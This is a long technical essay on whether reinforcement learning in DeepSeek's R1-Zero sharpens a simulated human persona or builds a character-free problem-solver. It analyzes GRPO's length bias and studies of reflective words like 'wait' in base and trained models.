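$$\frac{P(\text{wait} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{wait})} = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{wait})}{P(\text{correct})}$$

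So "wait" becomes more common in proportion to how much more often the base model's answers are correct when they contain it. In the example, answers with "wait" are correct 25% of the time, compared with 10% overall. The word doesn't have to cause the success, and it would become more common even if the base model wrote it mostly when imitating good mathematicians.

The frequency of "wait" can grow by a factor of at most 1 divided by the base model's success rate, which is a very loose limit on hard questions. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the limit allows "wait" to become up to a thousand times as common. A steep rise during training therefore isn't evidence against the sharpened simulacrum. Testing for that would require comparing the trained model's answers with the base model's correct answers to the same questions. The comparison matters most on hard questions,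 where collecting correct answers from the base model takes many samples.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The derivation covers only which answers a model gives, not how the network produces them, so it does not prove the sharpened simulacrum. A network that imitated a careful mathematician and a network that imitated nobody could give the same distribution of answers and earn the same score. The derivation also applies only to questions that appear in training. A new question has no answer key to condition on, so something else must determine how the training generalizes.

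The "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, the strict form of persona selection that Marks and colleagues describe, holds that what carries over to a new question is the revised guess about the writer. This claim is much stronger than the mathematics supports, because it adds an account of what happens inside the network.

Taken literally, the simulacrum reading also predicts that training should finish very quickly. In the earlier toy example, a careful solver is right 60% of the time and a confident guesser 10%, so each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the careful solver by 6. If the careful solver starts at 5%, three correct answers raise it to 92%, and after ten the odds in its favor are about 3 million to 1. R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers and was still improving after 8,000 steps, partly because DeepSeek had raised the length limit. Gradient steps are much smaller than full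 Bayesian updates, which would slow the selection, but the long improvement is easier to explain if the solver itself was getting better, as the looser version of the reading allows.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the conditioning view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give the model a probability exercise (heads) or ask it for a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Conditioning a predictor on a kind Assistant should change what the Assistant says without affecting how the user's coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the rest of the model's writing. The goals would then still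 be inside a persona, but this would no longer be conditioning in the strict sense.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

Without the KL penalty, the filtered model and a model that gives a single memorized correct answer every time would score equally on the objective. Korbak and colleagues call the second outcome distribution collapse. The penalty gives the filtered model a higher score, but only very slightly at a coefficient of 0.001. If a model drops nine tenths of the base model's correct answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL divergence rises by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, which lowers the score by 0.0023. The narrower model would still score higher overall if it were right even a quarter of a percentage point more often.

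*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result but treats it as only suggestive of what happens in practice. In the experiments it cites, an explicit KL penalty made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance. The same is probably true of R1-Zero. Its penalty was so weak that the number and size of its training steps better explain how far it moved from V3-Base.

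#### Foreseeing mistakes

A model writes one token at a time, and this makes the filtered model very hard to imitate. If $s$ is the text so far and $t$ a possible next token, the filtered model's probability for $t$ is

$$p^*(t \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s) \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s, t)}{P(\text{correct} \mid s)}$$

To match it, a network would have to predict how each token changes the base model's chance of reaching the right answer. DeepSeek thought this nearly impossible for long answers, which is partly why it chose GRPO over PPO.

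A network that can't foresee its mistakes can still earn more reward by catching them afterwards. It can write down a step, check it, and write "wait" when the check fails. Training could therefore make "wait" more common than it is even in the base model's correct answers, because writing it helps the network earn reward. That excess would refute the hypothesis that training only conditions the base model on correct answers. It would still be consistent with a human-like writer, since people who don't trust their foresight also check their work.

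Dymetman uses a tiny model to show what can happen when the trained model can't reproduce the filtered model. Of the 27 possible sequences of three symbols, the nine whose first and last symbols match count as correct. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't reliably make the last symbol match the first. At $\beta = 0.2$ it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would give about 49% to the other six correct sequences, which the trained model rarely produces.

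R1-Zero is far more flexible than this, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee for real language models. But the example shows that a model can end up with a narrow, rigid style because that style is easy to get right, so rigidity is poor evidence that a model has acquired goals of its own.

#### Sampling noise and the moving reference

DeepSeek estimated each update from 16 answers per question. If a turn of phrase appears in 1% of correct answers and a group has four correct answers, there is a 96% chance that none of them contains it. When one does, the update reinforces the phrase along with everything else in that answer.

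Huang and colleagues isolate the effect of this noise by giving every answer the same reward, so that there is nothing to learn. The model repeatedly samples answers and trains on them. Its parameters stay the same on average, but under a seemingly mild mathematical condition, the expected variety of its answers falls. A rare phrasing can all but disappear even though it earns the same reward as any other. The same holds if every answer earns a reward of −1.

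Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on the MATH problems with GRPO reduced the variety among its correct answers, although the ideal update would have left that variety unchanged. A penalty only on changes among the correct answers preserved more of it while letting accuracy rise further than an ordinary KL penalty did. The penalty didn't work perfectly, because all answers depend on the same weights and raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others.

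Replacing the reference model makes such drift permanent, because each new reference includes the errors accumulated so far. DeepSeek replaced it every 400 steps, about 25 times in all. In the ideal case the replacements would be harmless, because conditioning twice on the same fact has the same effect as conditioning once.

The model's use of "wait" could drift above or below its predicted frequency by chance. Repeating the run with different random samples would help distinguish drift from a useful habit. Drift should vary in size and direction from run to run, whereas a useful habit should grow every time.

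#### Shared weights

GRPO reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare, so hard problems strongly influence which habits the model learns. If rechecking helps on those problems, the model will probably also recheck its work on easy ones, where doing so doesn't change the answer. Apart from the cap on length, R1-Zero's reward did not discourage extra text, so training did little to remove the unnecessary rechecking.

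Idle uses of "wait" are weaker evidence than they seemed that the model imitates people, because an optimizer with no character could also produce them as a side effect of what it learned on harder problems. Idle uses are stronger evidence when they occur on problems as hard as those where rechecking helps.

### Two reasons to expect personas to survive

If the training objective doesn't determine the mechanism, something about how networks learn must determine it. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why training would keep using personas.

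One argument is that post-training may mostly elicit abilities that a base model already has. A base model has seen both good and bad code and can write either, but it often writes bad code because that is often the more likely continuation. Training it to write good code then requires few new abilities. The cited evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch.

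R1-Zero's training resembles both cases. Contest problems and their solutions are common on the web, and V3-Base could already solve some of them, so there was much existing ability for training to elicit. But a long run on hard problems with checkable answers resembles the chess experiment, where new ability appeared. The elicitation argument is probably right about the start of training but less reliable about the end.

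The other reason is that reusing personas is the simplest way to fit the training data. A base model has already learned to simulate many agents pursuing many goals in order to predict text, and developers then train it to talk as a helpful and knowledgeable person would. Marks and colleagues expect deep learning to adapt what the model has already learned, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

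I find this argument weaker for R1-Zero than for a chatbot, because so little of its training involved people. Solving an algebra problem doesn't require comforting, persuading or refusing anyone. To earn reward, the model had to produce correct calculations, working programs and valid deductions, and the base model could have learned how to do this from textbooks without representing their authors in much detail. Training would still reuse mechanisms the base model already had, but these could be the ones for producing worked solutions rather than the ones for portraying characters.

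Nothing in the training required R1-Zero to stop sounding like a person. Marks and colleagues suggest that personas might become less useful in settings very unlike human writing, such as reading industrial sensors or genomic data, or running hundreds of factories at once. R1-Zero was trained to solve written problems in English and Chinese, which is much closer to human writing. A mathematician thinking on paper is an obvious persona for that task, though one with few personal traits.

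### Networks that had nobody to imitate

Marks and colleagues' own counterexample shows that reward alone can produce an optimizer. In that example, Silver and colleagues (2017) started networks from random weights, and the networks learned chess and Go without human games.

R1-Zero, however, could not have started from a random network. When a random network plays Go against itself, one side always wins, so even the first game provides something to learn from. A random network would almost never write the correct answer to a contest problem in the required box, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. R1-Zero's training could only strengthen what had already appeared in text generated by a model descended from V3-Base.

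Reinforcement learning could not have built an optimizer from nothing, but it could have built one gradually. After thousands of updates, a model can write solutions that V3-Base would almost never have written, and reward can then reinforce those. Game-playing networks show where this process could lead if it ran long enough on tasks where imitating people stopped being useful, but they provide little evidence about whether 10,400 steps were enough.

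### Pressure towards circuits that model nobody

Critics on AI forums have proposed two ways in which reward might move a model away from personas even when it starts with them.

In one thought experiment, a model occasionally produces lucky, better-than-human samples, and rewarding them shifts weight away from the circuits that model people. This requires a reward that distinguishes excellent answers from good ones, which R1-Zero's mostly did not. For example, a brilliant proof idea and a routine calculation earned the same reward if they ended in the same number.

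A different version of the argument fits R1-Zero better. People publish tidy solutions and almost never 30,000 tokens of unedited working. As R1-Zero's answers grew longer, they became less like the text that its human-modelling circuits had learned to predict, even if no single step was superhuman. Those circuits would then have contributed less to the later parts of an answer, and other circuits might have taken over. If this happened, the end of a long chain of thought should look less like human writing than the beginning.

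One reply to the critics is that the model wrote the successful samples itself, so training only makes it behave as it does when it is lucky. This argument works for the filtered model, which is only a few bits away from the base. It works less well for a long run, because each round selects lucky samples from the model produced by the last round. Another commenter points out that DeepSeek mixed reinforcement learning with ordinary training on text, which would remove circuits that had drifted too far. DeepSeek did this for the finished R1 but not for R1-Zero, so any drift should be easier to find in R1-Zero.

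Penalizing wrong answers could matter as much as rewarding right ones. Wrong answers get negative advantages, which weaken whatever produced them, including human failings such as losing track of the reasoning or arguing towards a favored conclusion. A simulated mathematician who had lost enough of these failings would be hard to distinguish from a problem-solver with no character, at least on mathematics.

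The second proposal is that training could strengthen circuits that keep themselves active. Suppose a circuit raises the probability of certain tokens, and those tokens make the circuit more active later in the answer. If the answer is correct, the update strengthens everything that contributed to it, including this circuit. Over many rounds, the circuit could gain influence over the text without belonging to any character. The effect depends on the model training on its own answers, as R1-Zero did, because the circuit would not have influenced the tokens in text written by someone else.

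A commenter asked whether such a circuit could grow if it slightly lowered the expected reward. On average it couldn't, because the expected update follows the expected standardized reward, apart from clipping and the small penalty. A habit that makes answers worse therefore tends to weaken. To grow, the circuit has to improve answers, or at least do so little harm that noise in the updates can strengthen it. Harmless habits could develop easily in R1-Zero, because its answers ran to thousands of tokens and the objective barely distinguished between correct ones. "Wait" may be an example, if writing it once makes the model more likely to write it again.

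One test of the proposal is to suppress a feature of the network at one point in an answer and see whether the effect lasts or fades within a few tokens. If the proposal is right, long-lasting effects should be more common after reinforcement learning than before. But personas also persist, because text that begins in one voice usually continues in it. To show that a lasting circuit belongs to no character, one would also have to find it active in answers whose voices have nothing else in common.

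## The "aha moment" and tests of the base model

Late in its training, R1-Zero began to write "wait" far more often, and DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work. Outside researchers soon found that V3-Base sometimes wrote the same word before any reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning made an existing habit much more common. The size of that increase is better evidence about the two readings than where the habit first appeared.

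### What DeepSeek observed

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer throughout training. To see whether the model was also reflecting more, DeepSeek counted ten words that three experts had suggested as signs of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run.

DeepSeek also tracked "wait" separately. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

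The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was trying to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, where $a > 1$. The model squared both sides twice and reached the equation $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation.

This was a sensible place to stop, because squaring can introduce false solutions, and here it does. The four roots of the new equation add up to zero, but only one of them, $(\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$, solves the original problem. The excerpt that DeepSeek printed breaks off while the model is repeating its first steps, so it doesn't show whether the second attempt excluded the false solutions.

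*DeepSeek-R1* says the model learned to rethink in an "anthropomorphic tone", and calls the episode an aha moment for the researchers too. DeepSeek concluded that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. It also concluded that the sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" marks a distinct change in how the model reasons.

The ten-word count is weaker support for this than it looks. "But" and "however" are ordinary connectives, and a solution can include "but $x$ is positive" without reconsidering anything. Longer answers also contain more of every word. Liu and colleagues ran both models on 500 questions from the MATH dataset and found that correct answers averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both increases are about eightfold. If DeepSeek counted words per answer,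 which it does not specify, the ten words may not have become more frequent relative to answer length. The rise in "wait" is harder to explain by length, because its use went from almost none to large spikes while answers grew gradually.

### Reflection before any reward

Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base the 500 questions with DeepSeek's prompt, and some of its answers already contained reflection. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, as people do in online chats, and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. On a trigonometry problem, it wrote "Aha!" and introduced an identity that the usual solution doesn't need. In a third answer, it proposed checking for an error and verifying the problem's conditions again.

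The awkward silence is good evidence for the simulator view. It doesn't help solve the problem, and the obvious reason a text predictor would write it is that people write such things.

These examples show that V3-Base could write "wait", but not how often it did. In their counts, Liu and colleagues left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, and used fifteen more specific words and phrases, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". Even these produced some false positives. One answer included the instruction to increase a number and "check again", which was just the next step of a search. So they also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each response contained reflection. It made different mistakes, such as flagging a solution that merely moved from one candidate number to the next. Counting only the responses that both methods flagged removed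 many errors of both kinds.

They counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of its eight responses did, which makes reflection look more common than it is in individual responses. If a model reflects in 5% of its responses, about 34% of questions will count. V3-Base can therefore show what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection and still rarely write "wait", which fits DeepSeek's observation that the word was nearly absent early in training.

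The same group had already reported reflection in smaller base models a month earlier. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, tested models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama families. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already corrected itself on a problem that another team had used to illustrate an aha moment after reinforcement learning. Reflection became more frequent at higher sampling temperatures, which make unlikely words more probable. The study found no reflection in Llama-3.1-8B, but the group's March paper reports that Llama models often write "think again", so a negative result can depend on the details of the test.

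*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by researchers at the company Essential AI, tested whether a base model can correct mistakes in this way before its pre-training is finished. The researchers used 40 saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, from different points in pre-training. They gave each version worked solutions containing deliberate errors, added "Wait," at the end, and let the model continue. One small version, after about 198 billion tokens of training, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and the number 8. Across six sets of tasks, the model recovered from at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and task set.

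On grade-school mathematics problems, when a base model acknowledged an error after "Wait," it recovered about as often as when the text stated outright that there was a mistake. When it didn't acknowledge an error, it did about as well as with no prompt to reconsider. The experimenters supplied the "Wait," themselves, so these results don't show how often the models would stop to reconsider on their own.

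The models found it harder to correct their own mistakes. They did so at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations, on questions that every saved version of the same size had originally got wrong. With more pre-training, they admitted errors more often on all six task sets, but their ability to fix them improved less consistently. On trivia questions, the correlation with training compute was 0.73 for admitting an error and 0.09 for reaching the right answer. During pre-training, models seem to learn to sound as if they have noticed a mistake before they learn to fix one.

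*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists several other studies that found self-correction in base models and traces the word "wait" through open training histories. The claim that reward creates reflection from nothing is no longer tenable.

### Why the answers grew longer

DeepSeek described the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". On this account, the model learned to think for longer because doing so improved its results. Liu and colleagues propose that part of the growth could come from an unintended bias in GRPO.

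The bias arises when the training code divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If 4 of 16 answers to a hard problem are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Partway through an answer, the model can either guess and finish at 1,000 tokens, or keep working and finish at 10,000. If both answers are wrong, the token that begins the guess gets a weight of −0.58 / 1,000, or −0.00058, while the token that begins the further work gets −0.58 / 10,000, or −0.000058. Training therefore discourages guessing ten times as strongly as continuing, although neither led to a correct answer, and over many updates the model's wrong answers become longer.

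For correct answers, the bias instead favors shorter solutions. With an advantage of +1.73, each token of a 1,000-token solution gets a weight of 0.00173, while each token of a 10,000-token solution gets 0.000173.

Liu and colleagues tested a corrected version of GRPO, which they call Dr. GRPO, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It no longer divides by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Answers still grew longer while the reward was rising, but they mostly stopped growing once it levelled off, whereas with ordinary GRPO they kept growing. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

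It is unclear whether this bias affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues analyze the version of GRPO from DeepSeek's earlier DeepSeekMath project, which divides by answer length. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not, but R1-Zero's code may have differed from the formula. Liu and colleagues also found five open-source projects whose PPO code divides by length even though PPO's formula does not.

R1-Zero's answers suggest that the bias was not the main cause of the increase in length. The bias should lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones, but both became about eight times as long. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solved harder questions than V3-Base did, and those need longer solutions. Still, something must have lengthened the correct answers despite the bias, most likely the fact that longer work was more often right.

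DeepSeek did make one external change when it doubled the length limit at step 8,200, which made answers jump in length. An answer that runs out of space before giving a result can't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had penalized long rechecking even when it would have succeeded. The spikes in "wait" began at almost the same time, after step 8,000. The word was already appearing before step 7,000, so the new limit cannot have introduced it, but it may explain part of the sudden rise. Plotting "wait" per thousand tokens around step 8,200 would help show how much of the rise came from the new limit.

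The choice of algorithm may have mattered too. PPO usually applies its KL penalty to every token as part of the reward, so longer answers accumulate larger penalties. DeepSeek points out that this can keep answers from getting longer, and GRPO applies the penalty differently.

Length is also a poor measure of reflection in other models. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to combine three or four numbers into a target using arithmetic. Its answers first became shorter, because the model earned a small reward for finishing in the right format and learned to stop in time. From step 88 they became longer as it tried more combinations, which was useful because the task requires retries. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on ordinary mathematics problems, the number of reflective phrases did not rise and fall with answer length. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in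 *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied zero-RL to ten base models. One of them, Mistral-7B, produced longer answers because they filled up with incoherent text in several languages.

### Whether reflection corrects mistakes

The pilot study distinguishes four things that can happen when a base model reflects:

- It checks a correct answer and confirms it.
- It finds a mistake and corrects it.
- It replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In one case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had found $x = 12$ and changed it to $x = 4$.
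- It keeps reconsidering and never gives a valid answer.

Liu and colleagues call the last two "superficial self-reflection". In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in wrong answers. They argue that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, because only effective reflection increases reward.

Rewarding correct answers should make reflection more common if reflective answers are correct more often than the model's other answers to the same question. This can be true even when most reflective answers are wrong, because a weak model gets most of its answers wrong anyway. The finding about wrong answers therefore doesn't imply that reflection should become rarer. If a model solves a question 40% of the time and its reflective answers are correct 45% of the time, conditioning on correctness would make reflection slightly more common.

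Liu and colleagues made this comparison for R1-Zero in their March paper. They took the MATH questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, but in nearly half the cases the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others.

This is about what one would expect if reflection made no difference, but the test could easily have missed a benefit. R1-Zero scores 95.9% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems from the same dataset, so on most questions it has little room to improve. Selection could also hide a benefit, because a model that writes "wait" after noticing a mistake will do so more often in solutions that are going badly, just as people who see a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. Liu and colleagues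 add that reflection could help during training, by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it doesn't help afterwards.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran into the same difficulty in a larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO, collected more than a million answers from different stages of training, and used GPT-4o to identify those that changed strategy midway. Such shifts occurred in about 6% of answers and did not become more frequent with training. For their smallest model, answers with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others.

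That gap is misleading, because more than four fifths of the shifts came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from models changing strategy after a solution has gone wrong.

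Their intervention is better evidence about whether reconsidering helps. They had the model answer each problem once, then ran it again with an added instruction to wait and reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On the second run, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. So reconsidering can help on average, even in a model whose spontaneous changes of strategy are associated with failure.

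The study is weaker evidence about R1-Zero, because its models received much less training. Training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, while R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that shifts were rare, but in their setup R1 solved only about 53% of the MATH-500 problems. DeepSeek reports 97.3%, so R1 was probably not reasoning at its usual length in their tests.

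In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models, including an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, did after first reaching an answer on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of later reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

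After reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller of two models and 4.6 points in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned from examples of long reasoning, so reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model might have a different effect.

"Wait" could still be useful despite these results, because Kang and colleagues count as reflection only what follows a complete candidate answer. They treat a correction made halfway through a derivation as part of the first try. In DeepSeek's printed excerpt, the aha moment comes before the model has given a candidate answer, so it would not count as reflection under this definition. Some of the improvement in first answers could come from such early corrections.

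Confirming an answer is sometimes useful. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

The models rechecked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. If R1-Zero showed a similar pattern, it would fit either reading, since an optimizer could also apply a habit learned on harder problems to easy ones.

More recent models still improve their answers only to a limited extent by reconsidering them. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters encode a phrase. The puzzles were chosen because solving them often requires seeing the same clue in a new way. Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first answers, by between 0.6 and 11.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, but its visible reasoning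 averages only about 105 characters, so little of its actual process can be inspected. Among models with longer visible reasoning, Qwen 3.8 Max gained the most, at 8.4 points.

Models dropped between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues also counted 0.53 substantial changes of mind per rebus puzzle, 0.32 per AIME problem and 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. If R1-Zero is similar, Liu and colleagues tested its reflection on a dataset where it rarely had much to reconsider. Repeating their comparison on AIME problems would be a fairer test.

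### What a rise in frequency can show

Finding reflection in V3-Base doesn't favor either reading of R1-Zero, because both assume that reward reinforced an existing habit. It only rules out DeepSeek's more dramatic claim that reflection emerged by itself. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on zero-RL with a trillion-parameter model, similarly lists self-verification and "anthropomorphism" among its model's emergent behaviors.

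An increase in frequency is more informative if it is larger than what conditioning V3-Base on correct answers would produce. If training did only that, R1-Zero's correct answers to a question would contain "wait" as often as V3-Base's correct answers and be just as long. Nobody has published the comparison for "wait", but the answer lengths from Liu and colleagues allow a rough version of it.

Suppose V3-Base solved 70% of the MATH questions on average and R1-Zero solved nearly all of them. V3-Base's correct answers averaged 621 characters. The ideal conditioned model would give more weight to questions that V3-Base often failed, and if $L$ is the average length of its correct answers there, then

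$$0.7 \times 621 + 0.3 \times L = 4{,}965$$

This gives an $L$ of about 15,000 characters. V3-Base's wrong answers, which also come mostly from harder questions, averaged 1,039 characters. Its rare correct answers are very unlikely to have been fifteen times as long, so R1-Zero is not just V3-Base with the wrong answers removed.

A persona could still be involved. Training on one question affects the answers to others, so reward can favor one kind of writer across the whole dataset. If V3-Base occasionally imitated someone who works at length, rechecks often and is right more often than the writers it usually imitates, training could lead it to imitate that writer on every question, including those where a short solution would do.

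Such a takeover would look sudden even if the training pressure never changed. If the odds of this writer appearing started at 1 to 1,000 and doubled every 500 steps, the writer would produce 1.6% of answers after 2,000 steps, 20% after 4,000 and 80% after 6,000. A plot of how often "wait" appears would stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, much as DeepSeek's did. A checking circuit that belonged to no character could grow the same way, so the suddenness of the aha moment isn't evidence for either reading.

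Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest case of reflection growing from almost nothing. They rewarded only correct answers, and used GPT-4o to identify behaviors such as verification and backtracking because they consider counting words a weak measure. In Mistral-Small-24B, these two behaviors rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. Even a rate near 0% can give training enough to start from. If half a percent of answers contained a check, one pass through 8,000 training problems with eight answers each would include about 320 examples.

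In Qwen2.5-32B, both behaviors were common from the start and hardly changed, yet its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 61.9%. So a model can improve a great deal without reflecting more often. R1-Zero resembles Mistral more than Qwen in this respect, but we can't infer from its increased use of "wait" how much of its improvement came from reflection.

A direct test would be to give V3-Base the first few hundred words of R1-Zero's solutions and let it continue. If V3-Base then rechecked and succeeded as often as R1-Zero, it could already simulate this kind of writer, and reward had mainly made that writer more common. If it kept the tone but rechecked badly, reward must have improved the checking. The second result would count against the strict version of the sharpened simulacrum, in which reward changes only how common each simulated writer is. It would not distinguish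 the looser version from the character-free optimizer, because a simulated mathematician who has become better at checking and a checking routine that simulates nobody could both produce "wait" in the same places.

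## Where reflective wording comes from in models with open training histories

DeepSeek has released V3-Base and R1-Zero, but not the training text or the intermediate versions. Outsiders can sample both models and find "wait" in their answers, but they can't see when V3-Base learned to write it or from what text. They can trace this in a few smaller models whose developers published the whole training history.

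In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Zhizhuo Kou and colleagues used open training histories to trace where the word came from. Models picked it up from training text, usually text that contained long worked reasoning, and zero-RL almost never introduced it. Reinforcement learning then made the word more common, left its frequency unchanged or removed it, depending on the training recipe.

OLMo-3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has the fullest open training history. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training its 7-billion-parameter base model in three stages: pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, *mid-training* on 100 billion tokens of selected text, and a final stage on long documents. They published the data and the saved versions of the model from each stage, and then applied zero-RL to the final base model.

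### Counting one word in 120 models

Kou and colleagues gave problems from MATH-500 to 120 released or final models, sampled two to eight answers per problem, and counted every spelling of "wait". They grouped the models by how the developers had trained them, and treated a model as lacking the word if it wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens.

Counting a word is more reliable than asking another model to recognize reflection, but it measures something narrower. A count of "wait" can miss checks that a model makes without writing the word, and can include uses where the model checks nothing. Human annotators looked at 27 uses of the word by OLMo-3 after mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective.

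Kou and colleagues counted a released zero-RL model only if it reached at least half of its published accuracy in their tests and hit the length limit on fewer than 20% of its answers. They added this rule after some models had scored far below their published results, so it could look like they chose the data to fit their conclusion. The rule made little difference, because 17 of 18 runs support the conclusion with it and 22 of 23 without it.

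### Zero-RL from base models that lack the word

In those 17 runs the trained model stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. In the most striking case, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL raised accuracy from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the trained model wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens.

| Training | Model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per thousand tokens |
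|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, base lacks the word | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Zero-RL, base lacks the word | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | below 0.01 → 0 |
| Zero-RL, base lacks the word | Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Zero-RL, base lacks the word | General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35.8% → 89.5% | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
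| Zero-RL, base has the word | OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Zero-RL, base has the word | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

No other phrase filled the same role. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, sentences hardly ever opened with "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check". When a sentence did open with a phrase on their list, it was nearly always "however".

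The accuracy gains overstate how much mathematics the models learned. Qwen2.5-32B, the base of Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 10.8% with that project's prompt but 35.8% and 50.4% with the prompts of two other projects, so part of the gain came from learning to answer properly under an awkward prompt. Even from a baseline of 50.4%, the model improved by 41 points while almost never writing "wait".

The choice of base models is a bigger limitation. Eight of the nine belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and the ninth is from Mistral, so the result could partly reflect how Alibaba selects its training text.

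Fine-tuning on reasoning traces (long worked solutions, usually written by another reasoning model) had the opposite effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from base models that did not use "wait", 13 began using it, with a median of 3.54 uses per thousand tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers, started from the same base model as Open-Reasoner-Zero and reached about the same accuracy, but it writes "wait" more than a thousand times as often as Open-Reasoner-Zero does.

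The fourteenth model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was also trained on answers from a version of R1. It writes "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens but opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" extremely often. Models evidently copy the particular wording of the traces they are trained on, and that wording may differ even between data sets from related models.

### The exception

General-Reasoner is a zero-RL project that trains models on many subjects besides mathematics. Its version of Qwen3-4B is the only one of the 18 models in which "wait" became common. The base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, more than a hundred times as often. Most of these uses begin a correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." When Kou and colleagues sampled the model again with other settings and random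 seeds, the rate varied but never fell below 0.14.

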